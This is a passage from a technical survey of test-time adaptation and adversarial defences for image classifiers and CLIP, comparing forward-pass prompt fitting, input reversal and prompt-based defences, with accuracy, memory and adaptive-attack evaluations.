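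A restored picture can also look clean to a person and still differ from the images the classifier was trained on. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* describes SDA, a method that addresses this by fine-tuning the classifier before use on synthetic images from a diffusion model, so that the restored pictures resemble images it has trained on. Raman, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Turn Down the Noise*, instead update the classifier during use, with the help of the restored images. On CIFAR-10-C, their combination was 18% better on average than the best method that changed only the input, but only 1.7% better than the strongest baseline of any kind.

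## Prompts fitted with forward passes only

Fitting Tsai and colleagues' kernel takes gradients, which many deployed models can't supply. Before putting a model on a phone or a small chip, engineers often quantise it, rounding its numbers to a small set of values, such as the 256 that 8 bits allow. The rounding function is flat between jumps, so the gradient vanishes on the way back through the layers. Niu, Miao and colleagues (2024) add in *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes* that small devices often lack the memory for a backward pass, and that some specialised chips have weights nobody can modify. A commercial interface returns only the network's outputs.

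Quantised models also have more to gain from adaptation. In *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks*, Deng, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy widens as the number of bits falls. At the highest severity of ImageNet-C, a ViT-B scored 55.5% at 32 bits, 54.2% at 8 bits and 47.7% at 6 bits. For linear models, they prove that the extra squared error under shift is proportional to $2^{-2n}$ for $n$ bits, so each bit removed quadruples it.

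### A gradient from two losses

Even without gradients, an engineer can run the model and measure the loss. Let $P$ be the prompt, $L$ the loss, $z$ a random vector as long as the prompt, and $\varepsilon$ a small number. A Taylor expansion gives

$$L(P \pm \varepsilon z) = L(P) \pm \varepsilon\, z^\top \nabla L + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 z^\top H z \pm \dots,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels $L(P)$ and the curvature term. Dividing by $2\varepsilon$ leaves the slope of the loss along $z$, with an error proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, and multiplying by $z$ turns the slope back into a vector:

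$$\hat g = \frac{L(P+\varepsilon z) - L(P-\varepsilon z)}{2\varepsilon}\, z \approx (z^\top \nabla L)\, z.$$

If the entries of $z$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected value of $(z^\top \nabla L)\,z$ equals $\nabla L$.

Take a prompt of two numbers, $P = (2, 1)$, with the loss $L = p_1^2 + p_2^2 = 5$. The true gradient is $(4, 2)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $z = (1, -1)$, the two forward passes give

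$$L(2.1,\, 0.9) = 5.22, \qquad L(1.9,\, 1.1) = 4.82.$$

The difference is 0.40, the slope is $0.40/0.2 = 2$, and the estimate is $(2, -2)$. A step with learning rate 0.1 moves the prompt to $(1.8, 1.2)$ and lowers the loss to 4.68, although the prompt's second number moved the wrong way. If the draw had been $z = (1, 1)$, the estimate would have been $(6, 6)$. The two estimates average to $(4, 2)$, the true gradient.

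A gradient estimate from a single random direction gets less accurate as the prompt gets longer. The token prompts below have 2,304 numbers, and a random direction in that many dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of only about $1/48$ with the gradient. Averaging over more directions reduces the noise, but each one takes two more forward passes.

### Learning pixel prompts through queries

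BlackVIP, as Xiao and colleagues describe it, uses this estimate to learn pixel prompts for a model available only through an interface. A small network called the coordinator produces a separate prompt for each image, and the user applies it before submitting the image. Training needs labelled images because the loss compares the model's answer with the correct label. At each step, the user changes all the coordinator's weights by $+\alpha\Delta$, where each entry of $\Delta$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$, and submits the prompted images. The user then repeats the process with $-\alpha\Delta$ instead and computes the update from the two losses.

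With one estimate per step, every training image therefore takes two queries each time it is used. Training on 1,000 labelled images for 100 passes would take 200,000 queries. After training, each prediction takes one query. The service also has to return probabilities, because if it returned only a label, a small change to the prompt would usually leave both the label and the measured loss unchanged.

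### Token prompts fitted during use

When there are no labels, the loss has to come from the test images. *VPA* (Sun, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) fits token prompts during use by minimising the entropy of the predictions, the same loss that TENT uses. It keeps the model's weights frozen but still needs gradients to fit the prompts. It either adds learned vectors to the existing tokens or inserts new tokens beside them, and it discards the prompt after each batch or image.

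Sun and colleagues tested VPA on a CLIP transformer already fine-tuned on ImageNet after a linear probe. VPA raised the model's average accuracy on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet from 57.6% to 58.4% when adapting to whole batches, and TENT raised it to 58.0%. When adapting to one image at a time, using altered copies of it, VPA reached 59.3% and MEMO 59.0%. Prompts therefore did about as well as changing the weights, though neither gained much. DDA, the diffusion method, lowered the average to 50.1%.

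Niu and colleagues removed the gradients. Their method, forward-optimisation adaptation (FOA), inserts three learned tokens before the first layer of a ViT-B and fits them with an evolution strategy called CMA-ES. For each batch of 64 images, the procedure is:

1. Draw 28 candidate prompts from a normal distribution.
2. Run the batch through the model once with each candidate and calculate the loss.
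3. Rank the candidates, then move and reshape the distribution so that it favours prompts like the better ones.
4. Output the predictions made with the best candidate.

The loss adds a second term to the entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{x} H(\hat y_x) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\|\mu_i - \mu_i^S\|_2 + \|\sigma_i - \sigma_i^S\|_2\Big).$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the summary token at layer $i$ over the test batch. The values marked $S$ are the same statistics for clean images, which the engineer calculates once and stores. The second term is small when the test batch produces features like those of clean images. This term needs no labels, and 32 clean images are enough to calculate the stored statistics. FOA also shifts the final features by the difference between the stored mean and a running mean of the test features.

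Niu and colleagues calculated the stored statistics from ImageNet's validation images, and ImageNet-C consists of damaged copies of those same images. This could favour the method, though probably not by much if 32 images are enough to calculate the statistics.

They also tried both losses with different trainable parameters and optimisers, without the final shift of the features. The unadapted model scored 55.5%.

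| What is fitted | Optimiser | Entropy only | Entropy and stored statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation parameters | Gradients | 59.6% (TENT) | 70.5% |
| Token prompts | Gradients | 50.7% | 64.6% |
| Token prompts | Evolution strategy | 44.9% | 65.4% |
| Normalisation parameters | Evolution strategy | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The loss matters more than the choice between prompts and weights. With entropy alone, fitting the prompts made the model worse. VPA's prompts did better with the same loss, perhaps because VPA discards them before errors can build up. When the stored statistics were added to the loss, fitting the prompts with the evolution strategy was as accurate as fitting them with gradients. Freezing the weights did lower accuracy, since adapting the normalisation parameters with gradients and the full loss scored almost 6 points higher than adapting the prompts the same way.

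### Using the size of the loss difference

An evolution strategy uses only the ranking of its candidates, not how much better one is than another. *FOZO* (Wang and Wang, 2026) therefore replaces it with the two-sided estimate, averaged over $n$ random directions, which takes $2n$ forward passes. The prompt again has three tokens. The loss is similar to FOA's but compares statistics for each half of the network, shallow and deep, instead of for every layer.

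FOZO also shrinks $\varepsilon$, multiplying it by 0.9 after each batch until it reaches a minimum. If the loss rises more than 5% above its running average, which may mean that the images have changed, $\varepsilon$ returns to its starting value. Wang and Wang justify this with a bound on the expected loss after one step:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(P_{t+1})] \le L(P_t) - \eta\|\nabla L\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 \ell\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla L_B\|^2 + C\eta\ell\,\varepsilon^2 r.$$

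Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\ell$ limits how quickly the gradient can change, $\nabla L_B$ is the gradient on one batch and $C$ is a constant. $r$ is the number of directions in which the loss curves appreciably, and $\gamma$ is proportional to $r/n$. The second term on the right is the progress that an exact gradient would make. The third is the noise from random directions, which more passes reduce, and the last is the error from a finite $\varepsilon$. The length of the prompt doesn't appear, but the proof assumes that $r$ is far smaller than that length. The guarantee applies only between resets of $\varepsilon$.

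FOZO's lead over FOA comes entirely from shrinking $\varepsilon$. When Wang and Wang gave each method 1,400 seconds per corruption, FOZO reached 66.6%, FOA 65.7%, and FOZO with a fixed $\varepsilon$ 63.4%.

Deng and colleagues' method, zeroth-order adaptation (ZOA), estimates gradients for the normalisation parameters instead of a prompt. It uses a one-sided estimate,

$$\hat g = \frac{L(\theta + cz) - L(\theta)}{c}\, z,$$

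where $\theta$ is the parameters, $c$ is the step size and each entry of $z$ is, for example, $+1$ or $-1$. The pass that calculates $L(\theta)$ also gives the prediction, so adaptation adds only one pass. The curvature term no longer cancels. In the two-number example, the slope comes out as $(5.22 - 5)/0.1 = 2.2$ instead of 2.

When the feature statistics suggest that the images have changed, ZOA also stores the current change to the parameters. It keeps at most 32 of these changes and later learns how much weight to give each one. The method can run on a quantised model, but not on a chip whose weights cannot be modified.

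### Memory, passes and accuracy

Wang and Wang compared the methods on a stream of 75,000 images, 5,000 for each ImageNet-C corruption at severity 5. The corruptions came one after another, with no reset or warning between them. SAR, EATA and DeYO are refined versions of TENT that filter out images with unreliable predictions.

| Method | Forward passes per batch | Accuracy | Peak memory | Total time |
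|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1 | 55.6% | 819 MB | 94 s |
| TENT | 1, plus a backward pass | 58.3% | 5,495 MB | 208 s |
| SAR | 1 or 2, plus backward passes | 60.4% | 5,495 MB | 393 s |
| DeYO | Uses backward passes | 60.8% | 5,499 MB | 282 s |
| EATA | Uses backward passes | 61.4% | 5,496 MB | 218 s |
| FOA | 2 | 58.1% | 831 MB | 224 s |
| ZOA | 2 | 58.6% | 859 MB | 198 s |
| FOZO | 2 | 59.5% | 831 MB | 179 s |
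| FOA | 28 | 61.3% | 831 MB | 2,391 s |
| ZOA | 28 | 61.8% | 859 MB | 2,405 s |
| FOZO | 26 | 62.6% | 831 MB | 2,102 s |

With two passes each, FOZO reaches 59.52% accuracy and FOA 58.13%, the figures quoted in the abstract. FOZO is then faster and more accurate than TENT, but less accurate than SAR, DeYO and EATA. With 26 passes, it is 1.2 points more accurate than EATA and uses less than a sixth of the memory, but takes almost ten times as long. Getting the best accuracy with low memory therefore requires many passes, which may be too slow for a camera that has to respond immediately.

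The memory saving is smaller with smaller batches because it comes mostly from activations. Niu and colleagues measured 5,165 MB for TENT and 832 MB for FOA with batches of 64, but 648 MB and 372 MB with batches of four. They claim a 24-fold reduction by comparing 32-bit TENT with 8-bit FOA, whose memory they estimated as a quarter of 32-bit FOA's.

On 8-bit models, the three studies give rather different pictures:

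| 8-bit ViT-B on ImageNet-C | Niu and colleagues, 28 passes | Deng and colleagues, 2 passes, tenth round | Wang and Wang, one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 54.1% | 54.2% | 54.5% |
| FOA | 63.5% | 58.2% | 57.1% |
| ZOA | | 62.8% | 56.9% |
| FOZO | | | 58.0% |

ZOA did much better than FOA in Deng and colleagues' test but slightly worse in Wang and Wang's. Deng and colleagues' test stream went through all the corruptions ten times, which gave ZOA's stored changes more chances to help.

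Niu and colleagues emphasise that 8-bit FOA has a higher average accuracy than 32-bit TENT, 63.5% against 59.6%. But TENT's average includes a collapse to 2.3% on fog. Without fog, TENT averages 63.7% and 8-bit FOA 62.9%. At full precision, excluding fog reduces FOA's lead over TENT from 6.6 points to 2.0. Avoiding a collapse is a real advantage, but the overall averages can make it look like a general gain in accuracy.

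FOA and TENT have more similar accuracy on drawings. Niu and colleagues report that accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 59.5% without adaptation to 63.8% with FOA and 63.9% with TENT. On ImageNet-Sketch, it rose from 44.9% to 49.9% with FOA and 49.1% with TENT.

Prompts are also less effective on convolutional networks, whose early layers process only a small neighbourhood at a time. On an 8-bit ResNet-50, Deng and colleagues found that two-pass FOA reached 26.7%, compared with 31.6% for re-estimating the batch-normalisation statistics and 35.0% for ZOA.

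### Where adaptation during use breaks down

Benchmarks usually present one corruption at a time, with shuffled classes and batches of 64 images. A road camera may record fog and motion blur in the same minute, or only lorries for an hour. Most of the evidence on such streams comes from researchers comparing their own methods with rival ones, so they have an interest in the outcome.

Accuracy falls most on long streams. TENT averaged 59.6% when Deng and colleagues restored its original weights after each corruption. Without resets, it had fallen to 0.1% by the tenth round, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. CoTTA, which learns from averaged predictions and randomly restores a few weights, fell from 61.7% to 34.0%. TENT still averaged 58.3% on Wang and Wang's shorter stream, which also had no resets, so the damage seems to build up over time.

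Cui, Zhen and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Prompt Allocation and Tuning for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, give two reasons for such failures. A single set of weights that adapts to each new condition overwrites what it learned for earlier ones. And entropy has a trivial minimum, because a model that answers "dog" with complete confidence for every picture has zero entropy. They therefore keep a separate token prompt for each condition and minimise

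$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(p_i) - H\Big(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the prediction for image $i$ in a batch of $B$. If the model confidently labels every image "dog", this loss is 0. If it confidently labels half of them "dog" and half "cat", the loss is $-\log 2$, or about $-0.69$, which is lower. The second term discourages collapse, but it also assumes that a batch contains several classes. On an hour of lorries, it would push the model away from the right answer.

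Niu and colleagues tested skewed classes by presenting the images in class order, and mixed shifts by shuffling all 15 corruptions together.

| Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Standard stream | Class order | Mixed corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 59.6% | 60.2% | 56.9% |
| SAR | 62.7% | 60.8% | 61.4% |
| FOA | 66.3% | 62.1% | 62.0% |

They describe FOA as stable, and it had the highest accuracy on every stream. But it also lost the most accuracy, more than 4 points on each difficult stream, and its lead over SAR on mixed corruptions was only 0.6 points. This may be because the stored statistics describe clean images of all classes. A batch of lorries should therefore differ from them even in perfect weather, and no single prompt can suit both fog and noise. FOA's confidence was much more reliable, however, differing from actual accuracy on the mixed stream by about 5 points on average, compared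 with 29 for TENT. Wang and Wang report that FOZO stayed ahead of FOA on mixed corruptions too.

Small batches make the statistics noisy. If a batch holds one image with final feature $e$, and FOA shifts that feature using only the batch's mean, the mean is $e$ itself. The shifted feature is then $e + (\mu^S - e) = \mu^S$, which is the same for every image. Accuracy was 0.1% in this case, and a running mean over earlier images raised it to 59.0%. FOA can also store the features of single images and update its prompts after every few. Updating after every four gave 62.1% on Gaussian noise, compared with 60.3% for TENT with batches of 64. FOZO's accuracy in Wang and Wang's test was 60.9% with batches of four and 62.3% with batches of 32. All these methods still let one image affect the answers for others, which an attacker who can insert images into the stream might exploit.

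Freezing the weights does not by itself prevent these failures, since entropy alone ruined prompts as well as weights. Changing the weights does not always lead to collapse either. ZOA changes them, and its accuracy on the 8-bit ViT-B rose from 59.7% in the first round to 62.8% in the tenth, while FOA's stayed near 58%. When ZOA ran without its stored changes, its accuracy still rose slightly, to 60.2%. Both methods use stored statistics of clean images, which probably protect them more than frozen weights do. Neither study tested this directly by running TENT's gradient updates with the full loss through all ten rounds.

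Frozen weights make recovery easier, because deleting the prompt restores the original model exactly. The benefit on clean images was small in Niu and colleagues' test. After adaptation, FOA scored 85.1% on ordinary ImageNet images, TENT 84.8% and CoTTA 83.9%, compared with 85.2% for the unadapted model.

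## Undoing an attack by changing the input again

An adversarial perturbation is small by design, so a second perturbation of the same size can cancel it. Finding this second perturbation is hard because the defender has only the attacked image, not the original or the correct label. Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, search for it using the contrastive loss that Tsai and colleagues later used to fit their kernel. The attack targets only the class label, but it also raises the contrastive loss, plausibly because the small network that computes this loss uses the same features as the classifier.

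### The search for a reversing perturbation

Let $x_a$ be the attacked image, $\mathcal{L}_s$ the contrastive loss and $\varepsilon_v$ the largest change the defender allows. The defender looks for

$$r = \arg\min_{\|r\| \le \varepsilon_v} \mathcal{L}_s(x_a + r)$$

and classifies $x_a + r$. This mirrors the attacker's problem, with a loss that needs no label. The procedure is:

1. Add a little random noise to the image.
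2. Calculate the contrastive loss on several randomly cropped and recoloured copies, taking the other images from a stored collection.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and pull the image back if it has left the allowed range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, up to 40 times, and classify the result.

The classifier stays frozen, as with Tsai and colleagues' kernel. Mao and colleagues left blurring out of the random alterations because including it biased the search towards overly smooth images.

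They added the method to several existing classifiers and reported that it beat the best earlier defences by more than 7.5% on CIFAR-10, 5.5% on CIFAR-100, 11.8% on house numbers and 3% on ImageNet.

### A two-number example

Suppose an image consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the classifier is right when the score $3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.4$ is positive. In clean images the two numbers are always equal, so $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ can serve as a simple substitute for the contrastive loss. The attacker and the defender may each change either number by up to 0.2.

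| | Image A | Score | Image B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.4 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.1 |
| Ordinary attack | (0.6, 1.0) | −0.6 | (0.3, 0.7) | −0.9 |
| Ordinary attack, then reversal | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.4 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.1 |
| Informed attack, then reversal | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.2 | (0.3, 0.3) | −0.1 |

The ordinary attack uses the classifier's gradient, $(3, -2)$, so it lowers the first number and raises the second. That makes them unequal, and the reversal restores both images exactly. An informed attacker lowers both numbers by the same amount, so they stay equal and the defender finds nothing to repair. This attack is much weaker, and the classifier still gets image A right, but it gets image B wrong.

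### The case for resisting informed attackers

Mao and colleagues tested their defence against such an attacker, who maximises $\mathcal{L}_c - \lambda_s \mathcal{L}_s$. Here $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the classification loss, $\mathcal{L}_s$ is the contrastive loss, and $\lambda_s$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping the contrastive loss low. The attacker can change the pixels only by a limited amount, so keeping the contrastive loss low weakens the attack on the classifier. They call this a "lose-lose situation" for the attacker and report that the defence remained effective.

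The example shows that the trade-off is real, but this attack is more restrictive than it needs to be. Keeping the contrastive loss low is one way past the defence, but the attacker only needs the classifier to be wrong after the reversal, even if the reversal changes the image a lot. Mao and colleagues considered an attack that optimises for this directly and argued that the alternating optimisation would give unstable gradients. Unstable gradients make harmful perturbations harder to find, but such perturbations may still exist.

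They also prove that the contrastive signal raises an upper bound on accuracy, provided it carries some information about the class that the attacked image alone does not. But a higher upper bound doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, and the theorem shows only that the lower bound will not fall.

### Nine defences under adaptive attack

Croce and colleagues attacked this defence and eight others using knowledge of how each one worked. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or $2/255$ for the corrections to activations.

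| Test-time defence | Reported | Measured | Underlying model alone | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive reversal (Mao and colleagues) | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Hedge defence, which raises the loss for all classes | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary, which reinforces the model's first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Extra layer defined by a differential equation | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
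| Purification with a separately trained helper network | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Purification in one gradient step | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Purification with a jointly trained self-supervised task | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Corrections to activations | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Purification with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Every paper overstated its defence, by 4.7 to 52.5 points. Four of the defences made an already robust model slightly worse, and one made no difference. The other four helped, but they were added to models with little or no robustness, which remained far less robust than the robust models in the table are on their own.

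Contrastive reversal scored one point lower than the underlying model. Croce and colleagues ran it with batches of 50 images instead of the original 512, presumably to keep the attack's computation manageable, and this may have weakened the defence a little. The one-point loss is therefore poor evidence that the defence does harm, but much better evidence that its reported gain disappears under a stronger attack.

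A defence can lower robust accuracy because the reversal also changes the image, and an attacker who can predict that change can exploit it. A backward pass takes about as long as two forward passes, so 40 steps take about as long as 120 forward passes for each copy of the image. Three or four copies would account for most of the 407-fold increase in running time.

### Why ordinary attacks overstated the defences

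An attack can fail against a test-time defence for reasons unrelated to robustness, such as unusable gradients. To attack the whole system, the attacker has to differentiate through every step of the defender's search, and the gradient can vanish or explode over many steps. Some steps, such as bringing an image back into range, may have no useful gradient.

Attackers often get around this by computing the gradient as if the defence returned its input unchanged. In the two-number example, this shortcut gives $(3, -2)$ again, and so the same attack, which the defender can undo. Differentiating through the reversal works better. The reversal replaces both numbers with their average, so the final score is $(x_1 + x_2)/2 - 0.4$ and its gradient is $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the attacker lowers both numbers. Croce and colleagues warn that the shortcut can be weak against defences with many steps. They used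 it on contrastive reversal, so even 58.4% is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

Randomness also makes attacks harder. If the defence draws new noise and new crops each time, a perturbation that works for one draw may fail for the next. Attackers deal with this by averaging the gradient over many draws, which multiplies the computation needed to attack a defence that is already hundreds of times slower than the plain model.

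The test of the defence based on a differential equation had a subtler flaw. Its designers attacked the underlying network with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and tried the resulting images on the defended version. When Croce and colleagues repeated this test, accuracy was 60.9%, which looks like a gain of 7 points over the underlying network's 53.9%. But AutoAttack returns the clean image whenever it fails, and it doesn't strengthen an attack once the network's answer is wrong. Many of the transferred images were therefore clean, and others may have been only barely misclassified. When Croce and colleagues transferred images from an attack that kept raising the loss, accuracy fell to 52.2%.

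### Why reversal does little for natural shift

When Tsai and colleagues tried the same kind of additive prompt under natural shift and corruption, it barely helped on corrupted images and made a ResNet-50 worse on drawings.

One obstacle is the size of the change needed. If an attack changes each pixel value by at most 8 levels, a defender with the same limit can in principle reverse it exactly. But fog may lighten a dark pixel by 100 levels, which a change of 8 cannot undo, and no small change can turn a pencil sketch into a photograph.

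The size limit can't be the only obstacle, because removing it didn't help on noisy images. Attacked images are probably also easier to repair because the attacker has pushed them in one unusual direction that strongly affects the network. Nearly everything else in the picture still points to the right class, so a modest push back along that direction can be enough. A drawing differs from a photograph in many ways, so there is no single direction to reverse.

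### Pushing a CLIP image away from its features

In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) proposed a defence for CLIP that also changes pixels but, unlike contrastive reversal, needs no extra network. They found that adding weak random noise changed CLIP's features less for attacked images than for clean ones. They call this "false stability" and suggest that the attack traps the image in an unnatural region of feature space.

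Their method, test-time counterattack (TTC), tries to push the image out of that region. With $f$ as CLIP's image encoder, it looks for

$$\delta_{\text{ttc}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 4/255} \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|.$$

Contrastive reversal moves the image towards images with a low loss, whereas TTC only moves it away from where it is now. Doing this to clean images would damage them, so TTC first adds random noise and measures how far the features move relative to their length. If the ratio is 0.2 or more, TTC treats the image as clean and adds only the noise. Otherwise, it takes two gradient steps and averages the starting perturbation with the perturbations from each step, giving the last one 87% of the weight.

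Over 16 datasets, with an attack limit of 1/255, TTC raised CLIP's average robust accuracy from 2.7% to 39.2%. Random noise of the same strength raised it to only 3.9%, so the direction of the change matters. Average accuracy on clean images fell from 61.5% to 59.8%, but accuracy on ImageNet fell much more, from 59.7% to 49.4%. The average also includes a gain of nearly 11 points on satellite images, which random noise alone produced.

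Xing and colleagues used five steps against attacks of 4/255, which raised robust accuracy from 0.1% to 20.6% but lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet to 34.0%. An operator has to choose the number of steps without knowing how strong the attack will be, and Xing and colleagues advise no more than three.

The attacker in these tests had CLIP's weights but didn't know about the counterattack. Xing and colleagues describe an adaptive attack in an appendix, which maximises the classification loss after the counterattack, but their main results do not use it. An attacker who could keep the ratio above the 0.2 threshold while still changing the label would never trigger the counterattack.

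This affects the comparison with versions of CLIP trained in advance to resist attacks, the best of which scored 28.8%. The attacker had access to the complete defended model when attacking those versions, but to only part of the defence when attacking TTC. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) extends TTC by using several views of the image to guide the counterattack.

### Adapting CLIP's prompts to an attacked image

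Other defences adapt CLIP's prompts instead of the pixels. Most build on the observation that cropping or flipping an image weakens a perturbation fitted to its exact pixels. R-TPT (Sheng et al., 2025) makes altered views of the image and adjusts the text prompt to lower the entropy of each view's prediction. It then combines the predictions, giving more weight to views with higher estimated reliability.

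*Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents RITA, which also adapts text prompts. RITA makes 64 views of each image and keeps four prompts per class. For each class, it calculates the optimal transport cost, which is the smallest total distance needed to match the full set of view vectors to the full set of prompt vectors, rather than comparing their averages. It then chooses the class with the lowest cost. A cache of confidently classified views from earlier test images provides a second comparison.

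*TAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) inserts learned tokens, called prompts, into both the image encoder and the text encoder. A small network mixes five sets of these prompts differently for each image. The loss has an entropy term and a term that compares the features of the most confident views with stored statistics from ImageNet, much as FOA does. On ImageNet, the prompts scored 25.3% under attack before adaptation, 30.5% after adaptation with the entropy term alone, 57.6% with the statistics term alone and 61.7% with both. The prompts are first trained for 100 passes on ImageNet, so TAME is not purely a test-time method.

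The table gives average accuracy with attacks of 1/255. The studies used different datasets and settings, so small differences between rows mean little. The figures for R-TPT come from Zhu and colleagues.

| Defence | What it changes | Robust accuracy (plain CLIP) | Clean accuracy | Time per image | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | Pixels | 39.2% (2.7%) | 59.8% | Two gradient steps | Set out in an appendix, not used for the main results |
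| R-TPT | Text prompt | 50.5% (1.8%) | 61.1% | 1.70 s | Knows only about the altered views |
| RITA | Text prompts | 52.7% (1.8%) | 62.0% | 1.76 s | Knows only about the altered views |
| TAME | Tokens in both encoders | 51.6% (4.5%) | 63.4% | 0.17 s extra | None reported |

Much of this robustness comes from the altered views. When Zhu and colleagues averaged CLIP's predictions over the views without adapting anything, robust accuracy was 51.6% and clean accuracy was 61.1%. Under attack, R-TPT did slightly worse than averaging, and RITA did only 1.1 points better. The order was the same at 4/255, where averaging reached 33.8%, R-TPT 33.1% and RITA 35.0%. In Xing and colleagues' tests, averaging over nine flips and crops reached 33.3%, not far below TTC, but the results varied much more between runs.

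RITA's results also show that a repair for attacks may do little for natural shift. On the ImageNet variants V2, Sketch, R and A, it raised the average accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 from 1.5% to 46.2% when the images were attacked, but only from 57.1% to 60.0% when they were not. With ViT-B/32, it left accuracy on unattacked images unchanged on Sketch and lowered it by half a percentage point on R.

### How far to trust the CLIP results

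Zhu and colleagues designed their main attacks against the original CLIP, then ran the adapted model on the resulting images. They call one attack adaptive because it accounted for the altered views, but it did not account for the prompt updates or the cache.

A good adaptive attack should leave accuracy no higher than an ordinary attack does, because an attacker who knows about the defense can always fall back on the ordinary attack. But RITA's accuracy was higher under the adaptive attack (53.4%) than under ordinary PGD (52.7%), and so was undefended CLIP's (6.1% compared with 1.8%). The adaptive attack was evidently weaker than PGD, so it provides almost no evidence that RITA resists attackers who know about it.

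Wang and colleagues got a similarly odd result with AutoAttack, which is stronger than PGD. Undefended CLIP's robust accuracy fell from 4.5% under PGD to 0.1% under AutoAttack, but TAME's rose from 51.6% to 54.1%. A likely explanation is that images which only just fool the original model often stop working once anything changes, as Croce and colleagues found for the differential-equation defence. Wang and colleagues report no attack that optimises through TAME's adaptation.

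These figures therefore measure robustness to an attacker who has downloaded CLIP's public weights and does not know that the operator adapts the model. Such attackers exist, and the protection against them appears large. The robust accuracy against informed attackers is unknown, and earlier results are discouraging. CLIP has almost no robustness of its own, so the closest precedents are the four defences in Croce and colleagues' study that relied on similarly weak models. Their papers reported robust accuracies between 34.5% and 69.7%, which adaptive attacks reduced to between 3.7% and 33.7%.

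### Attacks that spread through a shared batch

Wu and colleagues showed in 2023 that when adaptation uses a whole test batch, attacked images in the batch can also cause errors on clean ones. A model that processes each image separately does not have this weakness.

Batch-normalisation re-estimation shows how the influence spreads. In Schneider and colleagues' formula, $n$ test images share the estimate with training statistics that count as $N$ images. If an attacker controls $m$ of the test images and shifts an activation by $a$ in each, the mean used for every image in the batch moves by

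$$\frac{m\,a}{N+n}.$$

If an attack shifts four images in a batch of 16 by 4 each, the mean moves by 1 when the training statistics have no weight. Giving the training statistics the weight of 48 images reduces this to 0.25. That weight also reduces the benefit of adapting to fog, so an operator has to balance protection against the attack with adaptation to fog.

The risk depends on what the images share, whether the method changes weights, prompts or pixels:

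- Re-estimated statistics and TENT share a mean and variance across the batch. TENT's weight updates can also carry the damage into later batches.
- FOA, FOZO and ZOA calculate their loss from the statistics of the whole batch and keep what they have learned for the next one.
- Tsai and colleagues' method fits one kernel to all the images in a batch.
- RITA's cache keeps views of earlier images, so an attacker could try to fill it with confidently mislabelled ones.

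DDA and TTC are not exposed to other users' images, and neither is MEMO if the operator restores its weights after each image. Contrastive reversal compares each image with a stored collection, so it is also safe from other users' images as long as nobody tampers with the collection.

TAME normally resets its prompts after every image for this reason. Wang and colleagues tested longer intervals on attacked ImageNet images. Resetting after every 32 images raised robust accuracy from 61.7% to 62.8%, but never resetting reduced it to 0.14%, about the level of random guessing. They suggest that either errors accumulated or the attacked images poisoned the prompts. The experiment doesn't show which, because each attack targeted only its own image. An attack designed to harm predictions on later images might do damage within 32 images, which is a considerable risk for a gain of 1.1 points.

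## Training prompts against attacks instead of retraining the model

A model trained in advance to resist attacks is easier to evaluate than a test-time defence, because it doesn't run a search that an attacker would have to differentiate through. The drawback is the compute needed for training, which prompts might reduce.

### A minimum over a maximum

Adversarial training looks for weights that do well on the worst perturbation of each training image:

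$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

To train a prompt $u(\cdot;\varphi)$ instead of the model, the engineer freezes $\theta$ and minimises $L(\theta, u(x+\delta;\varphi), y)$ over $\varphi$. In both cases, the engineer has to keep recomputing the attack throughout training, since a perturbation that fooled the old parameters may not fool the new ones.

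An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass. An attack of $K$ steps adds $K$ more of each, so adversarial training takes about $K+1$ times as long. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, measured 234 seconds per pass through the data for ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP ViT-B/32 and 551 seconds for adversarial fine-tuning, which is consistent with a two-step attack. Training prompts instead took 364 seconds, only a third less than adversarial fine-tuning, because each attack step still requires computing a gradient through the whole frozen encoder to the pixels.

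The number of trained parameters varies far more than the training time:

| What the engineer trains | Parameters |
|---|---|
| All weights of CLIP ViT-B/32's image encoder | about 88 million |
| A pattern covering a 224-by-224 image | 150,528 |
| An 8-pixel border for each of ten classes, on 32-by-32 images | 23,040 |
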